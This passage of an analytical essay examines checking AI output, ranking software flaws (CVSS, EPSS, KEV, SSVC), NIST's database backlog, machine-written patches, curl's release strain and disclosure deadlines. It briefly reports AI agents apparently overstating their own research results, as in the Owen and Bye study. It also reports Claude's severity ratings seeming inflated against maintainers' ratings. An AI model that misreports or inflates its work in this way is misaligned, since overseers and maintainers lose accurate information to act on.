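A checker's error rate can stay the same while its results get worse. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and trains the next model on them. This is how some AI systems learn to prove theorems. As the system finds the easy results, a growing share of its valid output repeats what it already has, and genuinely new results become scarce. Wrong candidates may be as common as ever. The share of newly accepted items that are wrong is approximately

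(*a* × *U*) / (*r* × *M* + *a* × *U*).

Here *M* is the share of candidates that are valid and new, and *U* is the share that are wrong. The checker accepts a fraction *r* of valid candidates and a fraction *a* of wrong ones. This is the base-rate problem again, except that the system's own success lowers the base rate.

Suppose half of all candidates are wrong, and the checker accepts 90% of valid candidates and 5% of wrong ones. Out of every 1,000 candidates:

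| New valid candidates | New valid ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Share of these that are wrong | Highest *a* that keeps the share at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 25 | 22% | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 25 | 74% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 25 | 97% | 0.02% |

The checker has to become ten times stricter each time new results become ten times rarer, to keep wrong results at a tenth of what it accepts. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Something similar may have happened at curl, where earlier tools had already found many of the easier flaws.

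Each new result also takes more candidates to find than the last. Suppose valid results are ranked from easiest to hardest to generate, and the chance of generating a particular one falls with the square of its rank. Finding twice as many different results then takes about four times as many candidates, all of which need checking.

In a system that trains on its own accepted work, a mistake can also spread. If each round of training doubles the odds of the system producing a wrong result rather than some undiscovered one, those odds grow about a thousandfold in ten rounds. Pulling each new model back towards a fixed starting point limits this growth, but the wrong result stays among the accepted work. Rejecting a valid result is less serious in this theoretical model, because the system can find it again later. With security flaws, rejecting a valid result may be the worse error, because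 an attacker might be the next to find the flaw.

The analysis is theoretical, so the percentages above are not estimates for a real system. It also applies much less when a proof checker like Lean does the checking, because *a* is then close to zero. It is mainly useful as a warning against testing a checker once, on easy material, and then relying on the result for years.

### Using AI to review research

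Peer review is a harder setting, since reviewers must judge validity, importance and originality together. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI should check papers' claims instead of writing reviews or predicting reviewers' scores. These scores are often quick judgements based on things like polish and small benchmark gains. A model that learns to predict them can produce any number of scores without anyone checking more claims.

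They define "verification pressure" as the hours needed to check every claim decisively, divided by the hours available. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, each needs ten hours, and reviewers have 5,000 hours. The pressure is 10,000/5,000, or 2, so reviewers can properly check half of the papers and have to judge the rest quickly. Write *V* for the share checked and *N* for the noise in quick judgements relative to the real differences in quality. In the model, the correlation between scores and quality is

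1 / √(1 + (1 − *V*)² × *N*).

If *N* is 1, checking half of the papers gives a correlation of 0.89. If submissions quadruple while the time available for review stays the same, reviewers can check only an eighth of the papers, and the correlation falls to 0.75.

The formula is somewhat too optimistic because it treats every score as a blend of a careful check and a quick judgement, whereas the paper describes reviewers who check some submissions and not others. For reviewers who work that way, (1 − *V*)² should be (1 − *V*), which makes the two correlations 0.82 and 0.73 but doesn't change the direction of the argument.

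Authors respond to how often reviewers check. Suppose the first hour of careful research adds 0.8 points to a paper's score, while an hour of polishing adds one point if nobody checks the paper and nothing if somebody does. When reviewers check half of the papers, polishing adds 0.5 points on average, so careful research is worth doing. When they check an eighth, polishing adds 0.875, and an author who cares only about the score has no reason to do any careful research. Even then, the scores in the example still correlate fairly well with quality, so a conference's good reputation might hide the change for a while. The model leaves out that many scientists also want to be right.

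You et al. therefore want AI to produce evidence that a reviewer can inspect, for instance by running a paper's code and comparing the results with its claims. If this cut the reviewer time for a decisive check from ten hours to two and a half, the conference could receive four times as many papers and still check half of them.

The gain disappears if the evidence is poor. In the same model, the effective effort of a check is the effort it takes divided by how decisive it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI report that takes an hour to read but scores only 0.1 for decisiveness therefore takes as much effective effort as the ten-hour check it replaces. Authors may also learn to game the check. In an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues at NeurIPS 2024 (cited in You et al.), an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could get past it with invented justifications. Catalini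 and colleagues' warning applies too, because a paper that has passed an unreliable AI audit may get less human attention than an unaudited one.

### Which work has a cheap outside test

The case for machine checking is strongest when people can define success in advance and a computer can quickly test for it.

| Work | Outside test | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a program crashes | Cheap: run the proof of concept | Whether the crash is a security problem |
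| Changing a program that has good tests | Cheap: run the tests | Anything the tests leave out |
| Proving a theorem stated in Lean | Cheap once the formal proof exists | Whether the statement is the intended one, and who deserves credit |
| Inventing a better way to train a model | Expensive: train models and compare them | Whether the gain will carry over to other uses |
| Reviewing a scientific paper | Partial: rerun the code and calculations | Methods, importance and interpretation |
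| Choosing between research proposals | None before somebody does the research | Nearly everything |

An expensive test can be worth running, because a model may describe its own results too favourably. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had not seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best methods achieved at most 15% of the improvement that the human researchers had obtained. The article's subtitle includes the warning that AI "will claim otherwise", but the 15% figure was measured and does not depend on how the agents described their work.

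R&D World reports on a trial in which AI agents reviewed their own drafts with the help of a second agent and outside tools. The agents could run hundreds of experiments unaided, but they struggled to judge whether the finished paper was good enough to publish or when to abandon an idea that wasn't working.

Some work needs no formal test because a person can judge it at a glance. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from Epoch's trials because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work.

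## Deciding which flaws to fix first

Once checkers have confirmed which flaws are real, maintainers choose which patch to write first, and the organisations that run the software choose which finished patch to install first. In *Prioritizing Patch Creation*, CERT/CC expects that patching every known flaw will take more effort than an organisation has available, so both groups need a ranking.

### What the ranking tools measure

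The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, with scores from 7.0 counted as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score depends on the flaw itself, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network or has to log in first, and how much damage an attack would do. According to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification from FIRST, the American non-profit that owns the system, the score is based on worst-case assumptions about everything else until someone adds facts about real attacks or the affected computer. The same flaw therefore starts with the same score on a payroll server on the internet and on a test machine in a locked room.

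FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it produces a new score for every published CVE each day. The original version was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). The SANS Internet Storm Center describes the current version as a machine-learning model with about 1,400 inputs, including threat reports and collections of published attack code.

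A small EPSS score can still matter to a team that leaves flaws open for a long time. If the probability of an attack stays at 2% a month, the probability over a year is

1 − 0.98¹² = 22%.

The score also covers attacks on anybody, so a company still has to work out whether it is a likely target.

In May 2026, Empirical Security, which helps to build EPSS, tested the existing version and a new one on the same data. The existing version scored 0.514 and the new one 0.633, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here*, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Empirical sells support for EPSS, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. Attack code has also become a less reliable input. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written proofs of concept now commonly appear after a prominent flaw becomes public. Empirical says the new version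 is better at recognising which published code matters.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which helps defenders prioritise flaws without forecasting attacks. To enter it, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of an attack, and a clear remedy, such as installing an update or removing the product. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts failed attacks as evidence, including attacks on decoy machines, but does not count scanning, research or a published proof of concept. The catalogue is a good guide to present danger, but it can list a flaw only after an attacker has tried to exploit it.

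EPSS and KEV cover only flaws with CVE numbers, so they are little help to a maintainer with 30 private reports, most of which have no number yet. The maintainer has to judge directly how severe each flaw is and how likely attackers are to use it.

### A decision tree with deadlines

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces a single score with a short series of questions. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019. Its general version sorts flaws into four groups: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle and immediate. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to use a version with fixed deadlines. Agencies must follow these deadlines from 7 December, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that certifies cloud services.

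An agency asks whether the flaw is in KEV, whether the affected machine is open to the public internet, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives total or only partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations:

| Flaw and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
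|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not on the internet | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, on the internet | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not on the internet | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| In KEV, on the internet | 14 days | 3 days* | 3 days | 3 days* |

*The agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

The same flaw can have different deadlines on different machines. If attackers can automate an attack on it, it gives them total control and it is not in KEV, an agency has 3 days to fix it on a public web server and 60 days on an internal one. A team that ranked by severity alone might start with any flaw that gives total control, but such a flaw can wait for the next major upgrade if attackers have not used it, cannot automate the attack and cannot reach the machine from the internet.

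The decision tree has no question about how much an agency depends on the machine, so an internal server that stores medical records can have the same deadline as one that stores lunch menus. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists business impact among the things a security team needs to know, along with exposure and evidence of exploitation.

Even a short list of urgent flaws can be more than a team can handle. At one large agency, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run KEV, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA cites a Verizon report that found organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the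 year before.

Agencies also need answers to the questions. CISA had published answers for only 45.8% of CVEs by June, according to Garrity in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells answers for the remaining CVEs.

FedRAMP has told cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. This is cautious, but an agency that assumed the same for every flaw would lose much of the benefit of CISA's table. It would use only the two right-hand columns, where no flaw can wait for the next upgrade. At the large agency, 60% of flaws would no longer qualify for the longest deadline.

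### Why severity alone ranks badly

According to Empirical, fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher can mean acting on more than half of all published flaws. A team with time to fix only a tenth of the flaws on its list would still have to choose from most of them.

AI-made ratings can make the choice harder. In September 2026, Garrity compared Claude's ratings in Anthropic's public ledger with those of the maintainers. Among the findings that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the high or critical groups and maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers must therefore have given lower ratings to at least

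(91.5 − 51.3) / 91.5 = 44%

of the findings that Claude considered high or critical.

In May, Claude had put only about 27% of its candidates in the top two severity groups. Anthropic gives those priority for review and reporting, so the 91.5% mostly reflects that choice and doesn't show that Claude rates nearly everything as serious. The gap between the two sets of ratings is better evidence that Claude's ratings are inflated. Garrity suspects that Claude makes a generic judgement when it has no instructions from a severity specialist. The ledger omits the CVSS answers behind each rating, which makes this hard to test. Some maintainers may also rate flaws too low, particularly if they don't know how others have deployed their software.

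To see what this does to a ranking, suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws. Attackers will exploit 14 of them, and the company has time to fix 100 before any attack begins. If it chooses at random, it prevents

100 × 14 / 1,000 = 1.4

attacks on average, counting one attack per exploited flaw. If a ranking places 60% of the exploited flaws in the top 100, the company prevents 0.6 × 14, or about 8.

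| How the company chooses 100 flaws | Exploited flaws it fixes, on average |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 1.4 |
| At random from 915 with a high or critical AI rating | At most 1.5 |
| At random from 550 with a CVSS score of 7 or more | At most 2.5 |
| From the top of a ranking that catches 60% | 8.4 |
| With perfect foresight | 14 |

The severity rows are generous because they assume that every exploited flaw has a high rating. A company could improve on them by fixing flaws that score 9.9 before those that score 7.1, but only if these finer differences help to predict attacks. Even with the ranking that catches 60%, about 92 of the 100 fixes go to flaws that nobody would have attacked, and five or six flaws that attackers would use remain unfixed. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* uses "efficiency" for the share of fixes that go to exploited flaws (precision) and "coverage"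 for the share of exploited flaws that get fixed (recall).

### How many flaws attackers use

The 14 in 1,000 matches VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit a stable share of about 1.4% of CVEs. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports this estimate and VulnCheck's count of 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

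Even if attackers exploit a stable share of flaws, security teams have more work as the total grows. If the share is 1.4% in both years, attackers exploited about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026 so far. Security teams would have to find twice as many urgent flaws in a list twice as long.

The percentage is only a rough guide. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, avoids dividing exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, so the number of published flaws can rise without any change in attackers' behaviour. The number of exploited flaws also depends on what counts as exploitation. Empirical has evidence of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month, far more than 1.4% of a year's CVEs, because it includes flaws from earlier years.

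Attackers do not seem to exploit AI-discovered flaws more often than others. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that about 1% of them had been exploited. VulnCheck credits 442 CVEs to Anthropic, two of which were known by November to have been exploited. At a rate of 1.4%, there would have been about six. Two or fewer would still occur by chance about one time in twenty at that rate, so this is weak evidence that the flaws credited to Anthropic are less useful to attackers.

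A flaw without a known attack may still be dangerous. Catalogues miss attacks that nobody notices, and a recently published flaw has had little time to be attacked. Some flaws stay unexploited because people fix them quickly, so a company that stopped fixing them because attacks are rare might see more attacks. Attackers also tend to exploit the easiest flaws first. Once enough companies have fixed those, a harder flaw that everybody ignored may become worth the effort.

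### Ranking by the cost of delay

Even a perfect forecast would not settle the order of work, because some fixes take much longer than others. A standard rule from operations research ranks each job by

cost of delay per day / days of work needed

and starts with the highest result. For a security flaw, the cost of delay is roughly the daily chance of an attack times the damage it would do.

Suppose flaw A has a 0.1% chance of being attacked each day, and an attack would cost $900,000. Waiting then costs $900 a day on average, and the fix takes nine days. Flaw B has a 2% chance of being attacked each day, and an attack would cost $20,000, so waiting costs $400 a day. Its fix takes two days. The rule divides the daily cost of waiting by the number of days the fix takes, which gives 100 for A and 200 for B, so B should be fixed first.

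If the team fixes A first, A stays open for nine days and B for eleven:

9 × $900 + 11 × $400 = $12,500.

If it fixes B first, B stays open for two days and A for eleven:

2 × $400 + 11 × $900 = $10,700.

Fixing B first saves $1,800, even though an attack through A would do 45 times as much damage. Fixing B first delays the fix for A by two days, which costs $1,800, while fixing A first would delay the fix for B by nine days, which would cost $3,600. The rule gives the lowest total cost for any number of flaws if one team fixes them one at a time and the daily costs stay constant.

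EPSS helps estimate the chance of an attack, and CVSS gives a rough idea of the damage, though in points rather than dollars. Neither measures the work needed to fix a flaw. CERT/CC notes that some patches require rebuilding a large part of a program while others are relatively small, but its patch-creation tree ranks only the priority of the patch. An easy fix for a moderate flaw can therefore wait behind a hard fix for a severe one, even when doing the easy one first would reduce the total risk.

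### Where the rule breaks down

A team can only guess the numbers in this calculation. If waiting for A costs over $1,800 a day instead of $900, A should go first. Few people can estimate the damage from an attack to within a factor of two, and Claude and the maintainers often disagree about which of four severity levels to use. The rule is more useful when the gap between two flaws is large. A one-hour fix for a flaw under attack should come before a month's work on one that outsiders cannot reach, even after allowing for any plausible error in the estimates.

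Flaws can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one flaw lets an outsider log in as an ordinary user and another lets any user become an administrator. Each may look moderate, but together they give the outsider control of the machine, so scoring them separately understates the danger. Fixing either one breaks this chain, so a team should often begin with the quicker fix and then reassess the other, since a score that reflects the combined danger would now be too high.

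A deadline can reverse the order too. Suppose the finder will publish the details of A after ten days, which would raise the cost of delay to $5,000 a day. If the team starts with B, it finishes A on day eleven, a day too late:

2 × $400 + 10 × $900 + 1 × $5,000 = $14,800.

Starting with A still costs $12,500, so A should now go first. But the order hardly matters if both patches will go out in the same scheduled release, because users remain vulnerable until then.

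KEV, EPSS scores and CISA's table are all public, so an attacker can work out which flaws careful organisations are likely to leave until later. An attacker with a particular target may also be willing to exploit a flaw manually. Tenable, which sells a competing way of ranking flaws, found that attackers could not automate attacks on 61% of the flaws they were actively exploiting. CISA's table partly allows for this by giving any flaw in KEV a deadline of 14 days or less, even if the attack needs manual work. But before the first known attack, a flaw that needs manual work and gives partial control of a public server can stay open for 60 days.

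A team could respond by spending a small part of its time fixing randomly chosen flaws from lower in the ranking, so that attackers cannot count on any flaw staying open. As with random checks on rejected reports, most of that time would go on flaws that turn out not to matter, so a team that cannot keep up with the flaws listed in KEV should probably not try this.

### The US database falls behind

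Rankings depend on someone describing each flaw in a standard way. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, used to try to do this for every CVE by adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, a step it calls enrichment.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) developed a large backlog in early 2024. By April 2025 its team had stabilised after a year of internal turmoil but faced a new surge of reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges*. The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up. NIST (2026) reported that submissions had grown by 263% since 2020, and that those in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST scientist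 Harold Booth told a conference in April 2026, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

On 15 April, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It now gives priority to flaws in KEV, which it aims to enrich within one business day, and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or classes as critical, according to ITPro. Other new CVEs still enter the database, but NIST labels them lowest priority. It marked its backlog of entries from before March 2026 "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular entry, but it promises to do so only as resources allow.

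The growth since April suggests that NIST had little choice. At their 2025 pace, NIST's analysts could have enriched about 36,500 entries by 13 November, or 36% of the 100,222 that VulnCheck had counted.

NIST no longer routinely gives its own severity score to a CVE when the organisation that submitted it has already supplied one, so users lose a second opinion. That organisation is often the software's vendor, which has an interest in a low score. If the submitter gives no score and NIST does not enrich the entry, a rule such as "fix everything above 7" cannot be applied, and a badly configured system might treat the missing score as zero.

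The missing product lists may matter more. Companies use software to compare the programs they run with the products listed in each entry. That software can miss an entry without a list, so somebody has to read the description. If 60,000 entries a year lacked a list and each took two minutes to read, a company would need 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work. Every other company that wanted the same answer would have to repeat that work or pay for it. Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, calls the change problematic because so many teams relied on NIST's assessments, though Bos's employer sells a replacement.

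Gaps in NIST's vulnerability database could also weaken EPSS forecasts, which use the database's details as inputs, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. NIST now gives first priority to flaws that attackers have already used, so the official description of a flaw in an obscure program not used in government may arrive only after the first attack.

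## Writing, releasing and installing the fix

After a team chooses which flaw to fix first, a programmer has to find its cause, change the code and check that the change breaks nothing else. The team may also have to repeat the change in older versions that people still use. It then releases the new versions, and users have to install them. AI has sped up the early steps far more than the later ones, so it helps some organisations much more than others.

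### Finding the cause and changing the code

A programmer who repairs only the line where a program crashed may leave attackers a second way in. Suppose a mail program has room for messages of up to 65,536 characters but never checks how long a message is. If somebody sends 70,000 characters, the program crashes in the code that copies the message, but the cause is the missing check. The code that handles attachments may lack the same check.

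According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Claude can trace a flaw to its cause, look for the same mistake elsewhere, and write a small fix with a regression test, which will fail if a later change brings the flaw back. A person then reviews the result. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), which introduces a tool for scanning and repairing companies' code, describes several teams that went from a scan to an applied patch in one sitting, where this had previously taken days of back-and-forth between security staff and programmers. Both are advertisements, so they are unlikely to include customers who lost time to bad patches.

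Testing the change is harder to rush. A hasty patch for the mail program might refuse any message of 70,000 characters or more. That stops the original attack, but an attacker can send 69,999 characters instead. Another patch might refuse anything over 1,000 characters, which stops the attack but also blocks a lot of ordinary mail. If the program's test suite contains only short messages, both patches pass every test. A careful tester would try messages of 65,536 and 65,537 characters, but only if they knew the real limit.

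### How good machine-written patches are

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the competing systems had to find and patch them without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them (80%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11.

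The organisers knew where the planted flaws were, so they could test each patch by attacking it. A maintainer who receives a patch for a newly discovered flaw can usually check it only with the finder's proof of concept and the project's existing tests.

Google DeepMind's patch-writing agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, after about six months of work. Researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, so the count doesn't measure how often the agent's first attempt was right.

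Today's models are much stronger, but they also write far more patches, so even a low error rate can leave many bad ones. Suppose AI writes 100 patches and 80 are right. All 80 pass the tests, but so do 5 of the 20 wrong ones, so about 6% of the patches that pass are wrong. A company that applied 2,000 patches because they passed these tests would have about 120 bad ones in its software. Some would leave the flaw open, and others would break something that used to work.

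Anthropic is more cautious in its disclosure policy than in its advertisements. It calls the patches it sends to maintainers "candidate" patches, labels their origin, and offers to help turn them into production-quality fixes. Maintainers also have reason to be careful, because curl's team found that one of Anthropic's reports recommended a harmful change.

### Curl's October release

A lot of work remains after somebody writes a fix. The curl team released version 8.22.0 on 2 September 2026 and would normally have waited eight weeks to release the next version. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, explains that the team shortened the wait to six weeks after receiving a report of a serious flaw, only the third it had rated high since 2021. It set the release for 14 October and promised an early warning to paying support customers as well as the usual packaging groups.

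On 7 October the curl team had 22 vulnerabilities to fix in the release. Two days later it had 24, a record for one release cycle, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 9, 2026*. That same week, Stenberg adapted the fixes for three older versions that curl still maintains. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* reports 55 separate patches for these versions, more than twice the number of vulnerabilities.

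If all three older versions had contained all 24 flaws, there would probably have been 3 × 24 = 72 patches. The older versions presumably lacked some of the flaws because programmers added the faulty code later. A programmer can't always copy a fix from one version to another, since the surrounding code may have changed.

The older versions let companies get security fixes without new features that might disrupt their systems. But the team had to release all four versions on the same day. If it had published the fixes for the newest version first, attackers could have studied them to find the same flaws in the older ones.

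Preparing the release also took time away from checking. The team stopped working on incoming reports for a few days beforehand so that it could assemble the release without interruption. Two days after the release, it had confirmed five more vulnerabilities. On the normal schedule, users would get fixes for these five eight weeks after the October release, however quickly they were written.

With a release every eight weeks, a finished fix waits four weeks on average. Releasing every six weeks cuts the average wait to three weeks, so users get fixes a week sooner. If a tool instantly writes a patch that would have taken a programmer two days, it saves users at most two days, and often nothing, because the patch still waits for the same release. But releasing more often adds work. The team published three trial versions of 8.23.0 before the final one, and each security release may also require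 another round of patches for older versions.

### Why owners repair their own code faster

Companies have reported fixing large numbers of flaws in software they own. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos model, and companies patched over 2,100 with Claude Security in the tool's first three weeks, according to Anthropic. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

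Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported in open-source projects by 2 November, though VulnCheck disputes what that count shows.

The companies' totals do not measure how fast they work or how much work remains. Fixing 2,000 flaws would clear 80% of a backlog of 2,500 but only 4% of a backlog of 50,000. The totals also mix serious flaws with trivial ones, and Anthropic's 18,000 "issues" may include wrong settings as well as faulty code.

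Anthropic's two-week average for patching a serious open-source flaw is also hard to interpret. It can include only flaws that somebody has already patched, and when Anthropic gave the figure in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. To see how misleading this can be, imagine ten flaws. Maintainers fix three of them in 14 days each, and the other seven are still open after 60 days. The average for the fixed flaws is 14 days, but the average for all ten will be at least

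(3 × 14 + 7 × 60) / 10 = 46 days.

Even so, owners probably get fixes to users faster, because they can avoid most of the waiting. The next table uses invented times to compare a program that other people install, such as curl, with a website whose owner runs the only copy.

| Step | Program that others install | Website run by its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause and write the change | 2 days | 2 days |
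| Test the change | 2 days | 2 days |
| Wait for the next release | 28 days | None |
| Wait for users to install it | 30 days | None |
| Total | 62 days | 4 days |
| Total if AI finds the cause and writes the change instantly | 60 days | 2 days |

The same AI tool halves the repair time for the website but saves only about 3% for the program. This is another example of the speed-up limit, because finding the cause and writing the change take half of the website's repair time but only a thirtieth of the program's.

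A company that finds a flaw in its own website can test a change on a private copy of the system and check the system's logs to see how people use it. One manager can order the change, move programmers from other work and decide when to release it. An outsider who finds a flaw in an open-source library has only the public code, and has to explain the flaw in a report to somebody who may not reply for weeks. Even if the outsider writes a perfect patch, a maintainer still has to accept it.

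Firefox is also open-source, so public code doesn't by itself make repair slow. Mozilla pays people to work on Firefox. In an earlier round of testing, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, including crashes that might not matter for security. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports, and Mozilla had fixed most of the problems by version 148. The curl team needed about two weeks just to reach an initial verdict on 45 reports.

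A volunteer project can also lose all its maintainers. Stenberg reports that the current maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl supports, will stop working on it in April 2027. He doubts that a new team with the necessary skills will appear by then, and curl may have to drop its support for the library. If nobody takes over, anyone who finds a flaw in Mbed TLS after that date can still write a patch, but nobody will be there to review and release it.

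### What attackers learn from a patch

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program line by line. If the new version of a mail program refuses messages over 65,536 characters, an attacker can guess that the old version mishandles them, and can attack everyone who has not updated. With commercial software, an attacker may have to compare the compiled programs without seeing the source code, which used to take much more skill and time.

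Silvanovich writes that language models have shortened this work so much that defenders can reasonably assume attackers need no time between a patch and an attack. Silvanovich, a security researcher, calls this working assumption imperfect. It is still safer to plan around than an average delay, because the average includes many flaws that no attacker was in a hurry to use.

If the assumption is right, people who update slowly are in more danger than before, even if they are no slower. If a company takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to build an attack from it, the company is exposed for 10 days. If the attackers need no time, the company is exposed for all 30. Many companies probably take much longer than 30 days, judging by how few known exploited flaws organisations had fully fixed in 2025.

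Sometimes a fix exists but users can't install it yet. A chipmaker may fix a flaw in its software and send the fix to a phone maker, which then takes months to include it in an update. As Willis (2025) of Google's Project Zero points out, the flaw is fixed for the phone's owner only when they install that update. Willis announced a trial in which, about a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publicly disclose that it had done so. Phone makers would then know to expect a fix, but attackers would also learn where someone had recently found a flaw.

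Installing every patch immediately is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Companies test updates first to avoid such accidents. While it tests, a company may be able to reduce its risk by switching off the faulty feature for a few days, which Silvanovich expects to become more common. Anthropic also recommends defences that work whether or not a patch arrives in time, such as asking for a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed records of network activity.

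Project Zero and Anthropic have reached different conclusions about how long to withhold the technical details after a patch comes out. Project Zero used to wait 30 days so that users could install the patch. Silvanovich now considers this delay pointless, and possibly harmful because it gives people a false sense of secrecy. Under the new policy, Project Zero publishes the details on a fixed day, regardless of when the patch appears. With a 60-day deadline, users have 50 days to install a patch released on day 10, but only five days to install one released on day 55.

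Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, down from 45. The delay still has some value even if expert attackers can already work out the details from the patch, because less capable attackers may gain a lot from them, particularly if they include a working attack. But defenders may need the same details to find out whether somebody has already attacked them, and Anthropic's policy allows earlier publication when attacks are under way.

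### How long a flaw should stay secret

In January 2027, Anthropic will cut its 90-day period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic argues that the old period was based on people writing fixes at human speed, whereas models can now help. It also reports that other people are finding the same flaws more often as models improve.

Whether a shorter deadline protects users depends on how often attackers find the flaw by themselves and on how many vendors meet the deadline. Suppose a vendor takes 60 days to fix a flaw under the old deadline, and attackers have a 1% chance of finding it on any given day. On average, they will know about it for 15 days before the fix comes out. If the vendor finishes by day 30 to meet a 30-day deadline, the average falls to 4 days. If the vendor still takes 60 days, the finder publishes the flaw on day 30, and the average rises to 34 days.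 In this example, the shorter deadline helps only if about 64% or more of vendors meet it.

| Daily chance that attackers find the flaw | Days known: fix on day 60, flaw secret | Days known: fix on day 30 | Days known: fix on day 60, flaw published on day 30 | Share of vendors that must meet the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 96% |
| 1% | 15 | 4 | 34 | 64% |
| 5% | 41 | 15 | 45 | 11% |

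A shorter, 30-day deadline does more harm than good if attackers rarely find the same flaws, unless nearly every vendor meets it. If attackers find the flaws quickly, secrecy offers so little protection that the 30-day deadline is worthwhile even when most vendors miss it.

Anthropic's announcement gives no rate of rediscovery. By early November, Anthropic had withdrawn about 6% of the entries in its public ledger because someone outside the company already knew of the bug. That figure is only a rough guide to the rate, because it covers only bugs that the other finder told someone about or fixed, and attackers generally do neither. The true rate could be much higher than 6%, or it could be low for attackers and high for the many defenders who now scan the same popular programs.

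Some evidence suggests that many maintainers will miss the new deadline. Anthropic has not yet published some reports of serious flaws that it sent to maintainers over 90 days ago. It has given those maintainers 30 more days, so they will have had at least four times as long as the new policy allows. These reports also show that Anthropic did not always enforce the old deadline. In June, VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed it without publication and another 168 that would reach it within a month. Maintainers who saw this might reasonably have concluded that the deadline was flexible, so the delays under the old policy may overstate how many would miss an enforced deadline.

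Curl would have trouble meeting Anthropic's new deadlines even though its team usually writes fixes quickly. It normally leaves 56 days between releases. If somebody reports a minor flaw the day after a release, Anthropic's 45 days run out about a week and a half before the next one. Anthropic may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, which would be just enough. For a serious flaw, the deadline is 30 days, and even with 14 more the team would have to release early, as it did in October. The team can do that once or twice a year, but would find it exhausting if every batch of reports contained a serious flaw.

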